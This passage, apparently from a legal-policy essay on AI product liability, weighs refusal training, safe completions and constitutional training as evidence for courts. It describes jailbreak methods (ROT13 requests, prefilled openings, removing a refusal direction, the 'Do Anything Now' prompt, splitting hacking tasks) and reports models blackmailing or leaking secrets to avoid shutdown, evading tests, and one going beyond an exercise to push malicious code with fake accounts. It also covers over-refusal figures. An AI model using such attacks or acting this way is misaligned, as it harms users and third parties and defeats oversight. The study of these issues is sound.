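| 4. Routine use by several developers | Companies can afford it and customers will accept it | How much harm it prevents | 8–9 |

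These steps match NASA's readiness levels only loosely. NASA's scale is based on how realistic the test was, not who ran it, so it has no real equivalent of step 2. It also relies on the environment not adapting to the technology. A heat shield that has survived re-entry will probably survive the next one, because the atmosphere doesn't change in response to the shield. But a safeguard can pass step 3 in January and lose that standing in February when somebody publishes a new attack.

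Methods also don't always go through the steps in order. Google was already offering its Model Armor filter to cloud customers when Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 90% of the time. Routine use is strong evidence that a safeguard is affordable, but only indirect evidence that it works.

The step a plaintiff needs to reach on the scale depends on what caused her injury. If an expert attacker caused it, she needs step 3. If an ordinary user caused it with a plain request, replicated evidence about plain requests may be enough, together with some proof of cost. When a chatbot responds badly to someone in distress, there is no attacker, so the hard test is a long, realistic conversation. Step 1 alone will rarely be enough, though a good laboratory result could start the argument under Texas's "reasonably achievable" wording.

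### Who produces the evidence

Developers run most of the tests because they have the models, the traffic and most of the experts. Ramakrishnan argues that tort law gives them a reason to investigate less thoroughly. A company that investigates a danger can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care. But it also creates documents that help a plaintiff prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same temptation for decades. In many dangerous industries, a regulator counters it by requiring tests, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. The duty to test in negligence law and California's burden of proof on manufacturers only partly offset the temptation.

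Ramakrishnan thinks replacing negligence with strict liability wouldn't fix this, because having evidence that a product causes harm would expose a company to even more liability if fault no longer mattered. He gives the example of a developer deciding how to release a risky model. If the company hosts the model, its logs may later contain evidence that a criminal used it. If it publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Because victims must prove causation, the company faces less liability if it makes the more dangerous choice. Under negligence, it at least has to worry that a jury will find that choice unreasonable.

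Outside testers are a partial answer, but he doubts that they are fully independent. Many leading testing organisations employ former staff of the companies they examine, and some of those staff probably still own shares in the companies. The testers also depend on the companies for access, which the companies can withdraw. Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with industry. An injured person may therefore struggle to find a qualified expert willing to testify.

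For that problem Ramakrishnan proposes a change that judges could make themselves. If a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself, the plaintiff should be able to reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The other remedies he raises would need legislation:

- extra damages if a developer that loses a case had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so
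- extra damages if it had not employed competent, independent testers to look for that kind of risk
- personal liability for directors and officers if a catastrophe follows and the company had no such testers
- penalties, extra damages or personal liability if a catastrophe follows and the company had left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, where the omission plausibly made the difference

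The last of these comes closest to a feasible-design rule. It would make step 4 of the maturity scale matter a lot, because a single comparable developer's practice could be enough. It would also lead to long arguments about which developers are comparable. The proposals about independent testers seem easier to apply, because a court can find out whether a company hired any. These proposals would do the most good if testers could publish their findings and didn't need the company's permission to test again.

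Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any change to liability will be enough. Companies would still decide what to look for, and a developer already facing a loss larger than its assets has little more to lose from a bigger damages award. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks in advance, and to give government officials or independent firms the power to check that they do so properly.

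## Refusal training

A language model that has only learned to predict text will usually continue whatever a user gives it, including a request for help building a bomb. Developers use refusal training before release to teach the model to decline such requests, so the model needs little or no extra computation to run. A developer who leaves refusal training out will therefore struggle to argue that it costs too much to run, and is more likely to argue that it doesn't work well enough or makes the product less useful.

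### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually start with supervised examples. They collect harmful and harmless requests and pair each with the answer they want, such as a polite refusal for a question about making nerve gas and a full answer for one about garden fertiliser. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely.

Examples can't cover every way of asking, so developers also collect preference data. Raters see one request with two possible answers, A and B, and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that

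P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Raters are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, and they should choose an answer that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time. If raters keep choosing refusals over drug recipes, the reward model learns to score refusals higher, including for requests that no rater saw.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its supervised version, because it can otherwise drift into strange text that scores well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training first on examples and then on preferences as typical. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the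 comparisons directly, which is called direct preference optimisation.

The mix of training data matters throughout. If every example that mentions poison ends in a refusal, the model will probably also refuse to help a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach.

### Deliberative alignment

A model that learns from examples has to work out the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures to this, and to models having to answer at once without time to reason. OpenAI's remedy was to teach the rules themselves to its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The training has four steps:

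1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It inserts the relevant safety rules into the system prompt and has a model answer safety-related requests while consulting them. A judge model that can see the rules filters out bad answers. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompt and keeps the request, the reasoning and the answer.
3. It trains the model on these records. The reasoning refers to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn their content.
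4. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can see the rules, to improve the reasoning.

Extending the method to new rules takes less work because no person has to write the answers. The model also learns to recall the rules while answering, which it doesn't in constitutional training, where the written principles only help produce the training data.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user wanted an untraceable payment method for a pornography site so that the police couldn't find him, and told the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decoded the request in its chain of thought, identified it as an attempt to get around the rules, went through the relevant policy and refused.

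OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark and harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark. It reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the safety training, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including the ability to reason at length.

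Outside researchers have since built their own versions. *STAR-1* (2025) combined safety policies from several AI companies, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 apply them to about 41,000 requests, and selected roughly 1,000 of the results for training. Training on these improved safety scores by 40% on average and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1%. Some unsafe behaviour survives the training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces it to the base model.

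### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach again with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had previously trained its models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how this training fails on a question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 supplied the components and figures when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. The wording changed the model's assessment of the user's intent, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

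Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The supervised examples teach three responses: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something safer. In reinforcement learning, one score s measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy and another score h measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

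Suppose a full recipe scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, because it is nearly a severe violation. Multiplied together, these give a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.1. A general explanation with a pointer to professional training might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning 0.6. Training therefore moves the model towards the general explanation. OpenAI rewrote its policy to match, and the test became whether an answer would meaningfully help someone do harm. For example, the model may describe common car-theft methods in broad terms but must refuse anyone who clearly states a harmful purpose.

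Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use requests, which have both innocent and harmful uses, and stayed about level elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious requests about crime. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 points on malicious ones.

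Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour:

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Products | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Products | Safe completions (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A plaintiff in Texas could cite that drop as a significant reduction in risk.

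Some of the measured gain in helpfulness comes from the grading scale. The automatic grader gave a bare refusal the lowest of four marks and safety advice the second lowest, so a model that politely redirects a would-be criminal almost by definition scores higher than one that only refuses. The human comparisons are better evidence, but OpenAI designed and ran the whole study. Its prompts came from ordinary users, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

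### Why the protection can be thin

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training in the Gemma and Llama 2 models mainly affected the first few tokens of the answer. An answer that begins "I can't help" nearly always continues as a refusal, but if an attacker can make it begin "Sure, here are the steps", the training does much less to prevent a harmful answer. Some services let developers write these opening words, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can do the same.

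In the same year Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a similar weakness inside the models. They took the average internal state of a model while it read harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction r in the model's internal space. To remove it they changed every internal state x to

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

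where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The 13 chat models they tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and with the direction removed they largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction to the internal states made the models refuse harmless requests too.

Later research has complicated this picture. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who separated the direction for refusing from the direction for recognising harm. A jailbreak can therefore switch off refusal while the model's internal states still mark the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between correct and false refusals.

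Better training can also extend refusals beyond the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard preference training. The models also resisted attacks that supply the opening words of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states separate harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer gets longer. This holds only if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the states there. A developer could use that signal to stop a harmful answer partway through.

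The 2024 results are thus a fair description of the open models of that time, but they give little reason to assume that refusal training is equally shallow in every current model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another of the company's own evaluations, in which half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an automated attacker not used in training, and Astra still refused most of them.

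Ordinary users of an app can't edit the model's internal states and usually can't choose the first words of its reply. If Grok had been trained to refuse to undress real people, most of the users Doe complains about couldn't have used either technique to get around that training.

### False refusals

XSTest, the benchmark that OpenAI used for o1, consists of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). When Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced it in 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its standard system prompt refused 38% of the requests outright. In tests with OR-Bench, a 2024 successor with about 80,000 such requests, models that refused more toxic requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

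Current models do far better on tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results for harmful and harmless requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic turned off its production monitors for these tests. It ran each model through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt, then ran most of them again with the safety instructions from its Claude.ai app.

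| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: API | Same, with app instructions | Harmless requests refused: API | Same, with app instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered |

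The figures reflect all of each model's training, including constitutional training, so they don't isolate the effect of refusal training. They show that a model can handle most harmful requests safely and still refuse almost no harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, the app's instructions cut unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47% but led the model to refuse about one in 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A plaintiff injured through a product that left out such instructions could propose them as an alternative design with almost no downside.

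Fable 5.1, the newest model in the table, also did worst on harmful requests without a system prompt. Anthropic found that most of the gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 would refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. For example, it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict, and many people who work with drug users would call that answer a good one. But any training that rewards partial help, including safe completions, risks teaching a model to give harmful detail after it refuses. A flat refusal can also be harmful, particularly when the user is talking about suicide.

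The rate of false refusals still varies by subject. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests for hacking code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused legitimate ones more often. A defendant whose customers are security professionals could reasonably cite that increase in its defense.

### Lost reasoning ability

Refusal training can also make a model worse at unrelated work. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this loss, the safety tax, by comparing a model's reasoning performance J before and after safety training:

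Δ = J(after) − J(before)

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. The term comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), in which Huang and colleagues gave safety training to open models that had already learned to reason. Training on a data set of direct refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points on one model and 14.64 on another. SafeChain, a data set whose examples include reasoning, lowered accuracy less. It also reduced harmful answers less on one of the models, so Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off remained.

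In Texas, a loss of 15 points would probably count as a substantial impairment of utility. But that loss came from adding blunt refusals to a finished reasoning model, which is close to the worst way to train refusals, and other researchers have since reduced it considerably. Careful selection of examples kept STAR-1's drop to 1.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several other remedies, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning, and notes that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. SAVeR² selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check.

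The loss of capability may never quite reach zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the remedies it covers still leave a slight loss. Developers of leading models don't publish scores for otherwise identical models without safety training, so outsiders can't measure how much capability was lost. Even so, the companies with some of the strongest refusals also sell some of the most capable models, which makes it hard for a competitor to claim that the loss would have ruined its product.

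### Differences between developers

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested American and Chinese models on openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the result reflects the model's training and not any monitoring that DeepSeek might add.

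The next summer's results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open model from another Chinese company with 30 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that required it to work as an agent and develop an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). It had apparently learned to react to malicious wording rather than to the work itself. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, although part of that difference comes from monitoring, because CAISI ran the American models with their outside classifiers switched on. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) likewise found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

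Results also differ among Chinese developers. "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training, worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. This comparison may be more useful to a plaintiff than the one with American companies, because a defendant can't attribute the gap to national differences in funding or regulation. A developer would find it very hard to defend releasing a model in 2026 on which one of the best-known jailbreaks still works.

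### What a court could expect

On the four-step scale, refusal training has reached different steps for different threats.

| Method | Plain harmful requests | Adaptive attacks | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals from examples and preferences | Outsiders have confirmed the effect (step 2) | Falls short of step 3 | Several developers (step 4) |
| Deliberative alignment | Outsiders have built working versions (step 2) | Stronger in OpenAI's tests, short of step 3 | OpenAI's reasoning models |
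| Safe completions | OpenAI's own controlled comparison (step 1) | Not tested in that comparison | OpenAI since GPT-5 |

The case for some form of refusal training is about as strong as such a case can be for plain harmful requests. Several companies use it, government testers have seen the difference it makes, and models refuse few harmless requests when developers do the training well. A company that offers a general chatbot to the public without it would need an unusual reason. Legitimate exceptions include research models and versions for vetted security teams, where the buyer needs answers that a public model should withhold.

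It is harder to say that a developer must use one of the newer forms. Safe completions address a real weakness of ordinary refusals, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that has moved in the same direction. But the best comparison still comes from the company that invented safe completions. A plaintiff harmed by a dual-use answer could reasonably argue today that a large developer should have used them, and would have more trouble making that argument against a small developer or about a model sold in early 2025.

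The case for relying on refusals alone is much weaker, especially where the possible harm is severe. Adaptive attacks defeated every trained defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, and in a test by Anthropic, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model that had refusal training but no monitor. Even with Astra's 91.5%, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

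Some attacks contain no single request that the model should refuse. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 with its safeguards in place and found no universal jailbreak. But its testers could split a hacking task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and in four sessions a weaker second model helped turn the pieces into a working exploit. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long conversation.

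Refusals can also disappear by accident from one version to the next. In late October 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the outside classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that this version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. SecureBio told OpenAI, which within two weeks supplied a corrected version that refused every request. Every version tested with its full production safeguards refused all of these requests.

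## Constitutional training

Refusal training usually depends on people to write examples and compare answers, often tens of thousands of times. Constitutional training hands much of this work to a language model, which rewrites and compares answers according to written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the method at Anthropic and called their list of principles a constitution. (Constitutional classifiers are a separate method, despite the name.)

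### The 2022 method

Bai and colleagues began with a model that already followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They gave it requests that testers had written to provoke bad answers. Suppose one of these asks what to slip a neighbour's dog to stop it barking at night, and the model's draft recommends a human sleeping pill. The first phase then goes like this:

1. A script picks one of 16 principles at random and tells the model to criticise its draft accordingly. The model writes that the pill could kill the dog, and that drugging someone else's pet is cruel and probably illegal.
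2. The script tells the model to rewrite the answer. The new version warns against drugging the dog and suggests talking to the neighbour or complaining to the city.
3. The script repeats both steps with other principles, until there are four revisions.
4. The researchers discard the criticism and train a fresh model on the request and the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second phase, the newly trained model writes two answers to the same request. Answer A flatly refuses, while answer B explains the danger and suggests talking to the neighbour. A separate feedback model reads both, along with a principle such as one asking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Suppose it gives B a probability of 80%. That judgement replaces a human rater's choice and trains a reward model, using the same formula as in refusal training. To match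 an 80% preference, B's score must exceed A's by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4

Reinforcement learning then makes answers like B more common. People still supplied all the comparisons about helpfulness.

The researchers also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before it chose. Its probabilities were then almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the model trained on those choices gave more extreme answers. They fixed this by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%, which in the dog example would cut the gap in scores from 1.4 to about 0.4.

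### The original results

Bai and colleagues paid workers to talk to the models and make about 18,000 choices between pairs of answers. At a given level of helpfulness, the workers found the constitutionally trained models less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm. The older models often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal, and could go on refusing for the rest of the conversation. The new ones almost never did this, and usually explained their objections.

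This was an impressive result for 2022, but the comparison favoured the new method. The workers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The older models were trained on earlier human judgements, made when workers simply picked the more harmless answer and so probably rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions, which a developer could also have given to human raters.

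Too much training also made the models harsh with users, or made them add stock reassurance to most of their answers, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Adding more principles made the revised answers more varied but no less harmful.

### From short lists to long documents

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, is much longer, at more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss had got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version, a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used that document in training. Anthropic has given up its copyright in the published text, so competitors can copy it for free.

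Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on explaining reasons than on fixed rules, although it keeps a few absolute bans, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document to generate training data and to rank answers. It is written for Anthropic's main models on general release, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

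OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". It leans more towards explicit rules. Neither document is itself a training method, since a company could publish a good constitution and barely use it. A design claim depends on how the developer gets the document's content into the model.

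In the 2022 method, the model learned only from answers that the principles had shaped. Newer methods also teach it the principles directly. Developers have a language model write many synthetic documents, such as essays, reports and stories, that discuss the constitution or show an AI acting on it. They train the new model on these documents before training it on example conversations.

### Experiments that isolate the effect

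*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods at Anthropic after Claude 4 had behaved badly in staged dilemmas. In one of them, the model works as an email agent and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and nothing to protect.

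Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

The team then got the same result from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, not the model, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote a first answer to each question, then reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no special training. This rewriting step comes directly from the revision step used in 2022.

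In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not need to be about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted through further reinforcement learning.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on open models. The simplest used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. One copy trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Both then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Since the conversations were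 identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

For a more realistic test, the researchers wrote principles about self-preservation and trained two larger Qwen models from Alibaba. They then put the models in dilemmas where an agent could leak secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

| Model | Misconduct with neither kind of training | After example conversations with written reasoning | After documents and example conversations |
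|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column imitates the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning that follows. The documents helped Qwen2.5 a lot and Qwen3 less. With up to 80,000 example conversations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, because both results were close to zero. A developer that skipped the documents could therefore argue that it got the same protection another way.

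Li and colleagues also compared three sets of principles built on the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with explanations, and a more detailed version of the rules as long as the explained one. Models that had learned only the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases, compared with 12% for the detailed rules and 2% for the explained ones. The experiment supports Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, but it doesn't show that detailed rules fail, because both longer versions reduced misconduct.

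Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, isolated the effect in a different way. They trained a small add-on to a model's weights using synthetic documents about a constitution, trained a second add-on using control documents, and subtracted one from the other. If C is the first add-on and K the second, the change to the model is

a × (C − K)

where the developer chooses the strength a. Subtracting K should remove whatever comes from training on extra documents of any kind. The result resisted more jailbreaks, although the training had included no harmful requests, and helped most in long conversations. Raising a strengthened the defence but made the model less willing to answer harmless requests.

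These results are consistent, but they come from a small group of connected researchers. Kutasov is an adviser on the Qwen study, and its lead researchers and Lowet all belonged to an Anthropic fellowship programme. Using open models makes the work easier for others to check, but the evidence still falls short of full outside replication on the four-step scale.

### What the method costs

The original method replaced a little over half of the human comparisons. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 comparisons made by a model for harmlessness, but kept 135,296 made by people for helpfulness. The method needed more computation, because four rounds of criticism and revision on every request meant generating nearly 1.5 million extra pieces of text. A developer does this extra work once, before release, and the finished model takes no more computation to run.

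Training on documents looks cheap too. The Qwen models learned from 41 million tokens of them, while a model of that size usually learns from trillions of tokens beforehand. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, so for a model with 32 billion weights

6 × 32 billion × 41 million ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

which is several hours' work for one modern data-centre chip. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, a commercial model would write the documents for about $600, before any rejects. Skilled staff cost far more, because someone has to write the principles, try many versions of the data and test the results. A large developer would struggle to call any of this unaffordable.

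There is less evidence about lost capability. The 2022 models that learned from written reasoning were slightly less helpful than those that didn't. *Reflect* (2026) found no significant effect on a school mathematics test or a general knowledge exam, but its method involves no training. The model instead revises each answer against the principles as it responds, which avoids the cost of training but adds computation to every answer. People loosely call both methods "constitutional", but a court may learn little about one from results for the other.

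### Why good test results may not carry over

Developers seldom publish comparisons of a product with and without constitutional training, because they would have to train a second large model. Kutasov and colleagues did their controlled experiments mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, which never chose blackmail in the tests. But the company improved other parts of the training at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of that perfect score came from the constitution.

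A perfect score can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training data. A developer that trains on the test can lose its best warning sign without making the model much safer. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

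The most worrying evidence comes from tests that accidentally reached the real world. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models entered outside systems after being wrongly told they were in a simulation.

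The testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards, so little except the models' training could have prevented the behaviour. Mythos 5 very probably had constitutional training, given Anthropic's practice since Opus 4.5. That training did not prevent the behaviour, but without a comparison model nobody knows whether it made such behaviour rarer. Newer models did better in the institute's tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

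### METR's review

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from its models' misalignment, meaning their tendency to act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited the cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training process and tests of the finished models. Based on the training process alone, it rates such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

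METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

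The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The three specialists had read Anthropic's best case for its models' safety and still preferred to rely on what the models couldn't do, but this doesn't show that constitutional training fails. The models' limits will be less reassuring as models improve. They also don't prevent a chatbot from injuring someone with bad advice, since that takes no exceptional ability.

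### Whether a court could name it as the missing design

A plaintiff in Texas has to identify a safer alternative design, and "constitutional training" is too vague to serve as one. Leaving out one rewriting step changed Anthropic's result from about 1% to 19%, yet both versions would count as constitutional training. The plaintiff would need to specify the principles, how to turn them into training data, and roughly how much data to use. She would then have to prove that the resulting model would probably not have injured her.

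This is easier if the defendant released the model's weights. Her expert could train a copy with the code that Li and colleagues published, then compare it with the original in conversations like the one that led to the injury. Only the developer can run that experiment on a closed model. That matters less in California, where missing evidence can count against the developer. The AI LEAD Act's broad definition of "design" would also help her.

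For many injuries, a plaintiff would do better to propose a method other than constitutional training. Jane Doe, for example, could point to refusal training or to a monitor that blocks the pictures. The experiments on blackmail and sabotage would do little to prove that a constitution would have protected her. They are more relevant when an agent harms a third party in a way nobody thought to prohibit. Even then, an expert for the defence would have ample evidence to dispute that a constitution would have prevented the harm, because Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes leading models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud in newly devised scenarios.

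Courts will therefore probably find it easier to fault the behaviour than the absence of a constitution. California's consumer-expectation test doesn't require plaintiffs to prove that an alternative design existed. In a negligence case, the plaintiff could use the published experiments to argue that the company knew of a cheap way to reduce this kind of misconduct and never tried it. That argument is fairly strong against a large developer of agents in late 2026, but weak if the model was sold before the experiments came out in May.

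A company's constitution could also become evidence against it. If the document forbids what the model did, jurors may wonder why the company released a model that did it. But the document won't always make clear whether the behavior was forbidden. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that put principles in conflict, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. Treating every published principle as a promise would also give developers a reason to publish vaguer principles or keep them private. Ramakrishnan similarly fears that liability discourages companies from investigating their own models.

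## Output monitoring with classifiers and probes

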